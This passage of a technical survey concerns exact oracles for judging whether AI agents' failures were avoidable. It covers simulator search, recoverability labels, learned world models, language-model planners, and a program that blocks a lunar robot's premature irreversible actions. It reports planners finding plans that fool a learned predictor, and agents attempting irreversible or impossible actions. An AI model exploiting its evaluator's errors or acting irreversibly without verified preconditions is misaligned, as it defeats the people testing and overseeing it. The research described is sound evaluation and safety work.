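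The false report is harder to defend when the policy brakes at $(3,4)$ and the brakes fail. The truck then passes through $(7,4)$, $(10,3)$ and $(12,2)$ and overshoots, although the policy braked on every move. The oracle reports a bug because the run failed from a state that is safe in its model. A tester who compares each recorded step with the model's predictions will notice a mismatch after the first move, where the model predicts $(6,3)$. The coasting run contains no such evidence because the brakes never failed during it.

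An error in the model can also make the oracle identify the wrong decision as the fault. For the policy that holds its speed at $(6,3)$ and again at $(9,3)$, the second decision is the fault if the brakes are perfect. If one braking attempt may fail, the truck must start braking at $(6,3)$ to be sure of stopping by 12, so the first decision is the fault. A repair based on the perfect-brake model would change only the second decision, making the policy brake at $(9,3)$. The truck would then stop at exactly 12 when its brakes work but overshoot when the first attempt fails.

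### Searching inside the simulator

Some errors arise because a person has to write the model by hand. If the policy runs in a simulator, the oracle can avoid them by searching in that simulator. Mehta and colleagues built their testing tool, AIProbe, on this idea. After generating a task with a starting state and a goal, it proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the range of each quantity, such as a coordinate, into 100 bins, and count how many bins separate the current state from the goal.
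2. Use this count as an estimate of the number of actions needed. Sample several random action sequences of that length and run them in the simulator.
3. Continue the search from the states where they end, with a new estimate each time. If a sequence ends in a failure state, go back a step and try others.
4. Stop on reaching the goal, or when the search reaches its depth limit.
5. If the search found no plan, run a breadth-first search, which tries all short plans before longer ones, to check that the task is impossible.

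AIProbe reports an agent error if it finds a plan but the agent fails the task, and an environment error if it finds no plan. It needs a simulator and the list of available actions, but no access to the agent's internals.

Mehta and colleagues tested the oracle on agents they had deliberately damaged. In a task where three agents must reach three landmarks without colliding, the original agents made about 98 errors in 10,000 tasks. Agents that couldn't observe each other's positions made about 4,700, and when the reward also left out the penalty for collisions, the count rose to about 9,000. In aircraft collision avoidance, the damaged agents made only 96 to 125 errors, compared with 263 for the original, because they happened to fly faster and so got out of the way. An agent trained with a wrong model can thus do better on a particular set of tests, and the oracle's lower error count is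 then correct.

The method assumes that the same actions always lead from the same state to the same result. This was a problem in the walking task BipedalWalker, where small rounding errors in the physics engine make runs differ. The original agent failed about 7,900 of the 10,000 tasks there, and AIProbe couldn't determine how many of these failures were avoidable. Delta, a testing tool presented in *Learning from the Test* (2026), also needs no written model and makes the same assumption.

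If outcomes depend on chance, a plan that worked once in the simulator shows only that success was possible. For the truck at $(3,4)$, if the brakes happened to work when the search tried them, the search would conclude that the state was safe. The oracle would again miss a bad outcome, even though the simulator includes brake failure.

The simulator can also behave differently for the planner than for the policy. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?* that their robot simulator often returned scrambled camera images during planning without raising an error. Each scrambled image was a mosaic of nine tiles, although the physical state was correct. The same corruption was rare in the official benchmark, which runs the policy directly.

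### A search that finds nothing proves nothing

Finding a plan proves that a task is solvable, but failing to find one proves that the task is impossible only if the search was exhaustive. The truck needs five moves to reach the goal from $(3,4)$, so a search limited to four moves finds no plan. An oracle that then labeled the task unsolvable would record no failure for a policy that never reaches the goal.

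Mehta and colleagues compared AIProbe's search with breadth-first search alone, giving each 30 minutes per task. The results show how much this matters.

| Task | Search | Plan found | Reported impossible | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava grid | Breadth-first | 3,062 | 6,938 | 0 |
| | AIProbe | 3,062 | 6,938 | 0 |
| Collision avoidance | Breadth-first | 9,975 | 3 | 22 |
| | AIProbe | 9,977 | 22 | 1 |
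| Flappy Bird | Breadth-first | 1,411 | 20 | 8,569 |
| | AIProbe | 1,472 | 817 | 7,711 |

In the lava grid, AIProbe's search and breadth-first search could both finish, and their results agree completely. In Flappy Bird, breadth-first search showed that 20 tasks were impossible, while AIProbe reported 817. AIProbe is supposed to use breadth-first search to confirm that a task is impossible, but it is hard to see how that could have confirmed 817 tasks when the same search on its own confirmed only 20. Most of AIProbe's 817 reports probably mean only that the search reached its depth limit.

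It is safer to count only plans and completed searches as evidence. On that basis, between 3 and 23 of the collision-avoidance tasks (0.03% to 0.23%) were impossible, so the 0.25% that Mehta and colleagues report in their main experiment is best read as an upper limit. For Flappy Bird, the range is 0.2% to 85%, which is too wide to tell how many tasks were impossible.

An oracle that relies on sampling can also mistake a recoverable state for a hopeless one. In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) returned a simulated kitchen robot to 48 recorded states, tried different sampled actions from each, and then let the usual policy continue. With four samples per state, 13 states had no successful run, but with 16 samples that number fell to ten. Three states that had looked hopeless were therefore recoverable, and the other ten could be too. The oracle also changed only one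 choice per run, so it couldn't find solutions that need a different policy later on.

If the objective is to avoid failure, a depth limit can cause the opposite error. From $(7,4)$, the truck can delay overshooting until its third move. An oracle that searches only two moves ahead would find no failure, classify the state as safe and report a false bug. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) uses limited lookahead in the games' emulator to block dangerous actions while the agent plays. This made all the tested agents safer on several properties, but it can't guarantee safety beyond the lookahead's horizon.

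### Is the REVERSAL-BENCH oracle conservative?

The benchmark *REVERSAL-BENCH*, by Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), tests whether a robotic system can still get back to a normal starting state. This matters for robots meant to keep learning without a person resetting the task after each attempt. The tasks include a cube that can fall off a table, sand that can scatter and cloth that can tear, and a setting controls how easily the damage becomes permanent.

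Shaik and Venkataraman used a "reset oracle" that saves the simulator's complete state, tries to recover, and then restores the saved state so that the original run can continue undisturbed. The recovery attempt depends on the task. For a moving point it searches for an escape route at full thrust, for a fallen object it tests whether the arm can reach it, and for a bent wire it measures permanent strain. The oracle labeled 44.9 million recorded steps and marked 28.3% of them as irreversible.

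They call these labels conservative and describe them as "a strict lower bound on irreversibility", because the oracle calls a state irreversible only when every recovery attempt has failed. The bound actually goes the other way. Recovery attempts always fail from a truly irreversible state, so the oracle marks all of those states. It also marks every recoverable state from which its routines happened to miss the way back. If $I$ is the set of truly irreversible states and $L$ the set it labels as irreversible,

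$$I\subseteq L,\qquad\text{so}\qquad |I|\le|L|.$$

If an oracle labels a state irreversible whenever its recovery routine fails, the number of states with that label is an upper bound on the number that are truly irreversible. Suppose an object has rolled behind a box, and the recovery routine only tries reaching for it directly. The oracle would call the state irreversible even if the robot could push the box aside. A tester who relied on that label would not count it as a fault if the robot gave up.

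The labels for fallen objects may not give either an upper or a lower bound. An object within the arm's reach may still be impossible to grip, so a state can pass a reachability test without being recoverable.

The benchmark contains some evidence that its oracle makes few mistakes. Each task has a twin with the same layout in which the damage can be undone, for example because a tray within reach catches the falling cube. In the twins of the navigation and tabletop tasks, no run ended in a state labelled irreversible. If the same oracle labelled those runs, this suggests it is not overly pessimistic, since a pessimistic oracle would have labelled some of those states irreversible. But the twins were designed to allow recovery, and ways back from other states may be harder to find.

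Results from a safety controller guided by the reset oracle give another reason for caution. In the most dangerous version of the tabletop task, 95% of runs ended with the cube out of reach, with or without the controller. Shaik and Venkataraman conclude that no policy could have prevented this, since the arm can't get round in front of the sliding cube. That physical argument may well be right, but the controller's failure adds little support for it. In an easier version, the cube was lost in 6.7% of runs with the controller on and 0.9% with it off, so the controller evidently wasn't finding the best available actions.

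### Learned models

If the oracle has no written model or simulator to search, a program can learn a model from recorded runs. Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues (2023) do this in *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* for standard control problems such as landing a spacecraft. Their program, CASTLE, clusters similar states and arranges the recorded runs in a tree. It then merges branches whose futures look statistically alike, producing a finite model with a probability for each transition.

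The first model is usually inaccurate, so CASTLE computes the policy with the best chance of success in that model, runs the policy in the real environment, and learns a new model from the combined data. It repeats this until the computed policies consistently solve the task. For Mountain Car, this took about 490,000 steps in the environment.

Muškardin (2024), in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, used the learned models to compare agents. A policy computed from the model steers the system to a chosen cluster of states, and then one of two learned agents takes over. Two spacecraft-landing agents had almost equal average rewards (280 and 283) but significantly different failure rates in eight of ten clusters. Two pole-balancing agents with perfect scores differed in six of ten clusters.

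A wrong model does little harm in this design. It may steer the system to the wrong place and waste a test, but the agents still succeed or fail in the real environment. Muškardin likewise assumes a solution exists only if at least one agent reaches a safe state from the starting position. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) goes further by starting with a run that solves the task, so each test has a known solution.

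Using the learned model to give the verdicts would be riskier. The first recorded runs come from an existing agent, so they contain plenty of data about the actions that agent usually takes and little about the alternatives. An oracle's verdicts depend on those alternatives, because it has to determine whether a different action would have worked.

A planner makes this worse because it searches for the plans the model rates best, including plans it overrates. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured this for neural networks that predict how a scene will change after a series of actions. In one task, an agent has to pass through a door in a wall. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predicted results, samples 300 more that resemble them, and repeats this 30 times. After every round, Tian and colleagues ran the current plan in the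 simulator.

The share of plans that reached the goal fell from 56% after 11 rounds to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, although the predicted results kept improving. The planner found a working plan at some point for 122 of the 148 problems, but for 64 of those, the final plan, which replaced it, failed. The network predicted success for final plans that ended on the wrong side of the wall.

With two planners and three networks, the final plan sometimes failed problems that an earlier plan had solved. It failed 14% to 68% of these problems in seven of the 13 combinations of network, task and planner, and at most 8% in the other six. The predictions did not help identify the failing plans. On the wall task, the predicted cost distinguished failing plans from successful ones about as well as chance.

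For the wall task, Tian and colleagues traced the problem to the training data, in which the agent moved two units per action in the images but only one in the recorded positions. After they corrected the positions, 82% of the final plans succeeded. They also raised the success rate from 39% to 76% without changing the original network. They added a second, small network that infers from the predicted states what actions would have produced them, and the planner penalises plans whose actions don't match.

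An oracle that trusted the original network's predictions would have reported false bugs, and more computing time would have made it worse. Unlike a robot, which must commit to one plan, an oracle can run the plan from every round in the simulator and report a bug if any of them succeeds. That would have proved 82% of the wall problems solvable, compared with 39% for the final plans alone.

### What could the agent have known?

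An oracle with a perfect model can still judge an agent unfairly if it has information the agent lacks. One example was the robot at the fork in the corridor, which couldn't see which branch ended in a drop. The same problem arises with language-model agents that have long-term memories, because a fact they stored weeks ago may no longer be true.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies when an agent should check a stored fact before acting. It uses two oracles. One has access to the true state of the world and identifies which stored facts are out of date. The other, which the paper calls an information-constrained exact planner, computes the best decision from what the agent knows at the time. The paper uses only the second to judge decisions, because an agent has to make the same choice in two situations that look identical to it, and it makes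 no sense to call that choice right in one and wrong in the other.

The second oracle compares deciding now with checking something first:

$$J(b)=\min\Big\{D(b),\;\min_{q}\Big(c_q+\sum_{o}\Pr(o\mid b,q)\,J(b')\Big)\Big\}.$$

Here $b$ is the agent's belief about the world, $J(b)$ is the lowest expected loss it can achieve, and $D(b)$ is the expected loss if it decides now, either to act or to decline. The other term covers every check $q$ that the agent can still afford and hasn't used. It adds the weighted cost of the check, $c_q$, to the expected loss afterwards, where $b'$ is the agent's belief once it knows the result $o$. (Wang and colleagues also forbid acting when the risk exceeds set limits.)

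One of the paper's examples is an agent about to ship something to an address it stored sixty days ago. Suppose the address has a 10% chance of being out of date. A lost parcel costs 2 if it contains ordinary documents and 20 if it contains something valuable, declining to ship costs 1, and a perfectly reliable check costs 0.5. If the check shows the address is wrong, the agent declines to ship.

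| Parcel | Ship unchecked | Check first | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.6 | 1 |
| Valuable item | 0.1 × 20 = 2 | 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.6 | 1 |

The agent should ship the documents unchecked. If they go astray, an oracle with access to the true address reports a bug, since declining would have cost 1 instead of 2, but the information-constrained planner reports none. The oracle with the true address can also miss bugs. If the agent ships the valuable item unchecked and the address turns out to be correct, that oracle reports nothing, while the information-constrained planner reports a gap of $2-0.6=1.4$ because shipping unchecked was reckless and succeeded only by luck.

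In a controlled test with 2,000 cases, the information-constrained planner approved a harmful action 1.7% of the time. An oracle with access to the truth would have counted all of these as mistakes, although no policy with the same information and aims could have done better on average.

This kind of oracle uses the agent's list of relevant facts and its estimates of how likely each is to be wrong, so it can't detect errors in them. If the agent never realised that a delivery depended on the address, the planner leaves the address out too, and the test doesn't flag the mistake. Wang and colleagues say that their planner is exact only within the modelled problem. To judge the agent fully, the tester also has to evaluate whether its beliefs were reasonable.

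Planning with hidden information is much harder in general, but Wang and colleagues could solve their equation exactly because each decision involved only a few facts and checks.

### Replaying the oracle's plans

The most direct protection against false bugs is to run the oracle's plan in the system where the policy failed. If actions are deterministic and the plan succeeds from the same state, the failure was avoidable, even if the model that produced the plan is poor. If the plan fails, the first step whose outcome differs from the model's prediction shows where the model is wrong. When the plan is meant to keep the system safe forever, the tester can stop once the system returns exactly to an earlier state.

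When chance is involved, one replay isn't enough. In the example with 10% brake failures, braking from $(3,4)$ would usually work in a single replay, which would seem to confirm the false bug. The tester would need 29 replays for a 95% chance of seeing at least one overshoot.

Replay also depends on restoring the state correctly. Before trusting their comparisons, Yuan and colleagues checked that the restored states matched the originals and that the first 16 actions had the same effects. They also repeated one complete run four times with identical results, but note that this doesn't prove the other runs are reproducible. In a physical system, the tester has to return the real truck to the same position and speed, and if the reported bug is false, the replay drives the truck past the limit. In software, part of the state may be on other people's servers.

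The main limitation of replay is that it cannot correct cases where the oracle wrongly excuses a failure, because there is no plan to replay. The tester can sample the excused failures and have other policies, people or a search in the real environment attempt the same tasks. A single success shows that the oracle's model is missing something, but if every attempt fails, the oracle may still be wrong.

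### Worst-case models and undecided cases

A tester who doesn't know which model is right can use two, one too pessimistic and one too optimistic. The pessimistic model contains only real actions and includes every real outcome of those actions, so a state that is safe in this model is safe in the world. The optimistic model includes every real action but only outcomes that can happen, so a state that is unsafe in this model is unsafe in the world. If the two models give different results, the oracle should report the case as undecided.

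Suppose the tester knows that at most one braking attempt can fail, but not whether one ever does. The pessimistic model allows one failure, and the optimistic model allows none. The table shows the verdict for a policy that overshoots from each position.

| Speed | Bug confirmed | Undecided | Failure unavoidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 11 | 12 | – |
| 2 | 0 to 9 | 10 to 11 | 12 |
| 3 | 0 to 6 | 7 to 9 | 10 to 12 |
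| 4 | 0 to 2 | 3 to 6 | 7 to 12 |

At speed $v$ there are $v$ undecided positions, so the doubt about the brakes matters most for fast trucks.

A program can learn such a pair of models from examples. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) builds the pessimistic model, which allows an action only where earlier successes guarantee that the action will work. Every plan this model produces reaches the goal, but it misses some plans that exist. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) adds the optimistic model, which allows an action wherever no observation has ruled it out, so if this model contains no plan, no plan exists.

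Suppose a robot has opened a door once, while holding the key and with the light on. The pessimistic model requires both conditions, and the optimistic model requires neither. If the robot later opens the door in the dark, the pessimistic model no longer requires the light. If it then fails to open the door without the key, the optimistic model now requires the key. The two models then agree, so no case involving this door remains undecided. Aineto and Scala prove that the models converge on the true one, given enough examples. Their proof assumes that each action has a single outcome, that the robot observes the whole state, and that an action's requirements form a simple list of conditions.

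Ranges can play the same role for probabilities. If the truck's brakes fail on the first attempt somewhere between 5% and 15% of the time, the best policy from $(3,4)$ overshoots in 5% to 15% of runs. A policy that overshoots in 40% of runs has a bug whatever the exact failure rate, but the oracle can't determine whether one that overshoots in 12% of runs does.

This method fails when the truck's true behaviour lies outside the range. If the road is icy and the truck loses a unit of speed only on every second braking attempt, neither brake model describes its braking, and some of the "confirmed" bugs are false. Widening the range to allow for ice, worn tyres and a heavier load makes the verdicts less likely to be wrong but leaves more cases undecided.

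## Can exact oracles judge language models on tasks with a formal model?

A large language model, a neural network trained to continue text, becomes a policy when someone describes a task to it in words, asks for the next action and carries out the reply. If the task has a formal model, an exact oracle can judge that policy. The definition of a bug has to change, but the oracle can stay the same because whether a state is recoverable doesn't depend on which policy is acting.

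### Bugs in a policy that reads text

The policies in earlier sections mostly picked the same action whenever they were in the same state, but a language model's action depends on its instructions, the task description and everything that has happened so far. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) defines such an agent as a possibly random policy that maps a history of calls and replies to the next call, so two histories that end in the same state can lead to different actions. For example, a language model driving the truck might brake at $(6,3)$ after an uneventful run, but hold its speed there if an earlier message mentioned a late delivery.

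A bug therefore belongs to a history $h$, with the prompt and the model's settings held fixed. Let $s(h)$ be the state in which the history ends, $P^\pi(h)$ the probability that the model fails when it continues from there, and $P^*(s)$ the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve from $s$. The history is a bug if

$$P^\pi(h)-P^*(s(h))>0.$$

The oracle computes the second term, but the tester has to estimate the first by running the model many times from the same history. For the truck whose brakes fail on one move in ten, the best policy overshoots 13.3% of the time from $(3,4)$. Suppose a language model overshoots in 5 of 20 runs, or 25%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 47%, so the model may be as good as the best policy. If it overshoots in 50 of 200 runs, the interval narrows to between 19% and 31%. The history then counts as a bug, because the model's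 failure rate is at least about six percentage points above the best policy's.

In a deterministic environment, a single failure from a recoverable state is enough to show a bug, because some policy would have succeeded with certainty. But a model that samples its answers will occasionally fail from almost any state, so nearly every history would count as a bug. Reporting only gaps between the model's success rate and the best achievable rate that exceed a chosen size, such as ten percentage points, is more useful, but it again requires repeated runs.

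Repeated runs are expensive. In the experiments by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, which used models from 2024 and early 2025, one run of an agent cost about three cents on average, so 200 runs from each of 1,000 histories would cost about $6,200. About 25 of the 1,000 histories would look like bugs by chance even if the model were optimal everywhere.

The same experiments illustrate how an oracle can show that a failure was the agent's fault. Each task had a description in words and a hidden formal model in PDDL, the standard language for planning problems. In the first version, the language model had to return a complete plan. In the second, it acted step by step, could inspect the state at any time, and failed as soon as it tried an impossible action. An agent in the second version could always have fetched the full description, written a complete plan and carried it out, so any drop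 in performance is due to the agent. The best result, from GPT-4o in both versions, fell from 77.5% of solvable tasks to 40%. Across all the agents, only 7.3% of actions followed a fresh inspection of the state, and about two thirds of the runs on solvable tasks ended with an impossible action.

### Grading explanations with a model checker

People also use language models to explain the decisions of other policies. An explanation might be that a robot turned left because the path to the right leads to a dead end. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* tests whether the language models get such facts right. The model checker Storm computes the highest probability of reaching the goal from each state and after each action, and the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state.

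Some questions are about a single state, such as how likely success is from there or which action is best or worst. Others ask whether a set of states contains a dead end, or which of two states is safer. The test covered seven small environments and used up to 20 cases of each kind, chosen to be difficult. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the environments.

| Question | Qwen3.5 | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 1B | Random guessing |
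|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which action is best? | 79% | 76% | 51% | 33% |
| Which action is worst? | 88% | 69% | 38% | 37% |
| Does this set contain a dead end? | 76% | 66% | 50% | 46% |
| All questions | 85% | 70% | 43% | 51% |

Half of the sets in the dead-end question contained a dead end, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Gemma 3 1B scored exactly 50% in all seven environments, which suggests it always gave the same answer. Qwen3.5 also scored 50% in two of the environments, job scheduling and dam control.

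The results on which state is safer are hard to draw conclusions from. In four environments every score was 0% or 100%, even for random guessing, so they probably come from only one or two pairs of states. In the scheduling and dam tasks, where the scores are more informative, Qwen3.5 picked the safer state 70% and 45% of the time, which is barely better than guessing overall.

A model that answers such questions well may still be a poor policy. If it picks a safe action 95% of the time, it survives only 36% of runs with 20 decisions where any mistake is fatal.

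### Finding the first wrong step

An oracle can also locate the step where a language model's plan goes wrong. In *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, Kumar and Cohen (2026) use this to improve the model's prompt. They ask the model to write its plan as the trace of an imaginary program, with steps such as listing the possible moves from a cell. A simulator replays the plan and stops at the first impossible move, because the state after it is undefined. They then add the correct answer for that step to the prompt as an example. After 60 practice problems, the prompt stays fixed and the model solves new problems without the oracle.

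In four of the five test domains, Kumar and Cohen also correct the first move that is possible but not optimal, which requires knowing every optimal next action. The planner Fast Downward finds the length of an optimal plan. Another planner, K\*, lists plans from shortest to longest, so it can produce every plan of that length. The first actions of these plans are the optimal next actions.

For the truck at $(8,2)$, the quickest way to the goal takes four moves, and there are two ways to do it:

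- hold, brake, hold, brake
- brake, accelerate, brake, brake

Both holding and braking are therefore optimal. A tester who compared the model with a single optimal plan might wrongly report one of them as a mistake.

Listing all the optimal plans can take a lot of computation. Crossing an open 8×8 grid from corner to corner takes 14 moves, and there are 3,432 shortest routes. The tester can get the same set by checking each action separately. When every move costs 1, an action that leads from $s$ to $s'$ is optimal exactly when

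$$1+V^*(s')=V^*(s),$$

where $V^*$ is the cost of the best plan. This takes one optimal plan for the current state and one for each neighbouring state.

The table shows how the corrections affected the results of DeepSeek V3, a model from late 2024, on 100 new problems per domain. A plan is valid if it contains no impossible moves, and successful if it also reaches the goal.

| Task | Valid before | Valid after | Successful before | Successful after |
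|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 grid with two rooms | 40% | 89% | 33% | 89% |
| 10×10 maze | 20% | 40% | 16% | 21% |
| Sokoban layout without boxes | 21% | 63% | 17% | 49% |
| Sokoban with one box to push | 19% | 46% | 13% | 20% |
| Blocksworld with five blocks | 50% | 68% | 48% | 66% |

The model learned to avoid impossible moves more reliably than it learned to reach the goal. In Sokoban, a legal push can leave the box stuck in a corner, and an example of which pushes are legal doesn't show which ones do this. Kumar and Cohen report that the share of valid plans entering a dead end fell from 50% to 10% with more practice problems. But this figure is for the version without boxes, where every move can be undone and there should be no dead ends. It is therefore unclear what the figure measures.

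Locating the error helped more when the prompt did not include a drawing of the maze. In a test with Claude Haiku 4.5, correcting the first error without the drawing led to a success rate of 30%, compared with 8% for giving correct examples from randomly chosen states. With the drawing, the rates were 57% and 51%.

The method also tolerates oracle errors better than the debugging loop for decision trees, which acts on every verdict. When Kumar and Cohen corrupted half of the corrections at random, Claude Haiku 4.5 still solved 35% of the mazes, compared with 55% when all the corrections were right.

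### Do language models recognise impossible tasks?

Until now, a failure from a dead end has never counted against the policy. But a language model can say that the task is impossible. If the tester counts correctly saying so as a success, the best policy succeeds from every state, and a model that keeps trying from a dead end has a bug. The oracle then has to prove that no plan exists.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues scored their agents this way. They made some tasks impossible with small changes, such as removing the only truck in the destination city. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.0 recognised only 32 of 360 such cases. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and none was trained to reason at length before answering. In a separate study, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model from 2024, recognised 27% of impossible Blocksworld tasks.

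Current models do far better on everyday problems. For *BANGLAPLAN*, Masud, Alam and Islam (2026) wrote 1,000 planning problems in Bangla on topics such as appointments, journeys and supplies. Of these, 256 had no solution. The table compares the October 2026 results with those of the older models.

| Model | Test | Impossible tasks recognised | Solvable tasks called impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
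| GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 families | PDDL tasks | 8.9% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning off | BanglaPlan | 64.1% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning on | BanglaPlan | 90.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | BanglaPlan | 92.2% | 2.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | BanglaPlan | 99.6% | 0.8% |

The last column is needed because a model that called every task impossible would recognise all the impossible ones. Qwen3.5 without reasoning called 41% of the solvable tasks impossible.

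Besides the age of the models, the two tests differ in what it takes to show that a task is impossible. In one BanglaPlan problem, a student needs 10 minutes to print her exam card at a shop that opens at 8:00, and then 25 minutes to reach the exam. She can make it if the gate closes at 8:45, but not if it closes at 8:30. Addition settles this, whereas proving that a PDDL task has no plan may require ruling out a huge number of action sequences. A near-perfect score on BanglaPlan therefore doesn't show that a model can recognise a dead end that takes a search to prove. BanglaPlan's reference answers also came from people rather than an exact solver, with another language model as a check.

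*ACPBench* (2024) more directly tests whether a language model can tell if a fact can still become true or an action can still become possible. It takes reachable examples from recorded runs and unreachable ones from quick proofs, some of which use a simplified problem where actions never undo anything. A fact that is unreachable in the simplified problem is also unreachable in the real one. This approach makes the answers certain but leaves out facts that only a full search could prove unreachable.

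A harder version makes the model produce answers instead of choosing them. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports very uneven results on it. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3.5-27B scored 93.1% on checking plans, 56.9% on identifying reachable facts and 6.9% on identifying reachable actions. Across the models studied, larger size and longer reasoning helped with checking single steps but did little for reachability. Even with the complete reachable sets in the prompt, Qwen3.5-27B's scores rose only to 70.0% on facts and 10.0% on actions. The study covers only open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters, well below the strongest available.

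The strongest models are good at finding plans for solvable tasks. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp created 360 new tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. GPT-3.5 solved none of them, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. In results they added in 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, compared with 234 for the best conventional planner, which had 30 minutes per task on a single processor core.

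This makes a language model useful as part of an oracle. A validator can quickly check any plan, so a valid plan proves that a state is recoverable whether a planner or a language model wrote it. Planners and language models also have different strengths. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 tasks in a domain about making sandwiches, where the best planner solved 31, but only 16 in a domain about planetary rovers, where the best planner solved 34. Together, Gemini and the three planners solved at least 282 of the 360 tasks, which is the sum of the best result in each domain.

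### Formal conditions on irreversible actions

A program can check each action before the agent carries it out, instead of judging the whole plan afterwards. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) do this in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* for a simulated robot that repairs equipment and delivers cargo at a Moon base. A language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, proposes the actions, and a separate program allows or blocks each one.

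The program treats actions differently depending on whether the robot could undo them:

- It allows a reversible action unless it knows that one of the action's preconditions is false.
- It allows an irreversible action only if it knows that all of the preconditions are true.

For example, removing a module from a powered unit permanently damages the connector, so the robot needs permission from Earth first. If the model proposes the removal before permission has arrived, the program holds it back. When a precondition of an irreversible action is unknown, the program looks for the set of measurements that would settle it with the least effort. It never treats the model's beliefs or reports as known facts.

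Huang, Wei and colleagues prove three theorems about this arrangement. Only the third depends on how good the planner is.

| Guarantee | Does it hold for any planner? | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The robot never takes an irreversible action with a false precondition | Yes | Measurements are correct, and actions change only what the model says they change |
| Every policy that verifies preconditions has to spend at least a certain amount of time on this | Yes | The policy acts only on the time and what it has verified |
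| Every run ends with the goal reached or a justified stop | No, the planner must find a valid plan whenever one exists | As for the first, plus actions and measurements sometimes succeed and a plan always exists |

The first guarantee would hold even if the language model were trying to cause damage. The third doesn't apply to a real language model, because nobody can prove that it will always find a plan. A justified stop shows only that one irreversible action can no longer be taken safely; another route to the goal may still exist.

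In 58 runs with the language model in a physics simulator, the program held back all 23 irreversible actions that the model or the researchers proposed too early. Under a rule that allowed anything not known to be impossible, the robot carried out all 21 such actions in 36 runs, and eight of them had a false precondition. On the harder missions, the median run took 991 seconds with the checks and 801 without. About 0.7% of the sensor readings were wrong, so the assumption of correct measurements did not fully hold. In separate simulations with randomly added sensor errors, hazardous actions first appeared at an error rate of 5%, in two of 1,000 trials.

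The guarantee is narrower than safety as the earlier sections use the term. In five of the 58 runs, an item ended up on the ground, where the robot couldn't pick it up, and the mission failed. The classification counts picking up and placing items as reversible because it assumes that these actions succeed. The theorem also covers only the preconditions that the designers listed. An exact safety oracle would also search for later consequences, but it would need a model that includes dropped items.

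### Do results on puzzles carry over to other tasks?

Language models could do well on formal tasks from memory, since many of the puzzles are decades old. Corrêa and colleagues tested this by replacing every meaningful name with a random string. Gemini 3.1 Pro then solved 231 tasks, down from 245, while GPT-5 dropped from 205 to 152. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised the disguised puzzle in four of the eight domains. In the other four, which it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks than before, so memory explains little of its success there.

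A more serious difficulty is that formal tasks provide information that people usually leave out. PDDL lists every action and its effects, and each BanglaPlan problem has enough rules to leave exactly one correct answer. But someone who asks an assistant to tidy up their files doesn't say which ones they would miss. A model can be excellent at working within stated constraints and still fail to notice what a user has left unsaid.

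Poor results can also understate what an agent could do at work, where it could often write a program or call a planner. Corrêa and colleagues allowed no tools. But tools don't always help. When Huang, Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B write a program to list the reachable states, its score on reachable facts fell from 56.9% to 35.4%, mostly because the program described the problem incorrectly. Whenever the program's list was correct, the final answer was correct too.

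*Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* suggests that its scores indicate how far to trust the same models where no oracle exists. A low score may be a reasonable warning, but a high score is much weaker evidence that a model can be trusted, because scores don't carry over reliably even between formal tasks. Qwen3.5 answered 99% of the questions correctly for the wolf, goat and cabbage river-crossing puzzle, but only 59% for job scheduling.

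## Can recoverability be computed in real software environments?

Many agents based on language models now edit files, run commands and send emails in software that nobody has described in a planning language. A tester can usually check whether such an agent succeeded, but finding out whether it could still have succeeded from a given point in its run requires a search, which most current benchmarks don't attempt.

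*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a typical example, MettleBench, which consists of 82 tasks rewritten from five engineering benchmarks, including SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench 2.0. Each task has a hidden list of checks, and the agent succeeds if the final state passes all of them. Zhuang and colleagues confirmed beforehand that every task had a solution, so each starting state is recoverable, but the benchmark doesn't test whether any later state is. If the agent keeps failing the same check, the run ends after five submissions and counts as a failure. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the tasks. Its failures may include runs where it had destroyed a file it needed and runs where it never found the right command.

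OSWorld and WindowsAgentArena, which test agents on desktop computers, also check only whether the agent completed the task. ToolSandbox and AppWorld, the simulated app environments that Wang and colleagues used, can detect broken rules and unintended changes as well as task completion. These checks catch more harm, but they don't show whether the agent could have reversed a change.

### A model with eight states

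We can see the difference in a model with three facts: live data exists, a valid backup exists, and an outsider has been notified. The agent has four actions.

| Action | Requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | live data | a valid backup exists |
| Delete | live data | the live data is gone |
| Restore | a valid backup | live data exists |
| Notify | nothing | an outsider knows |

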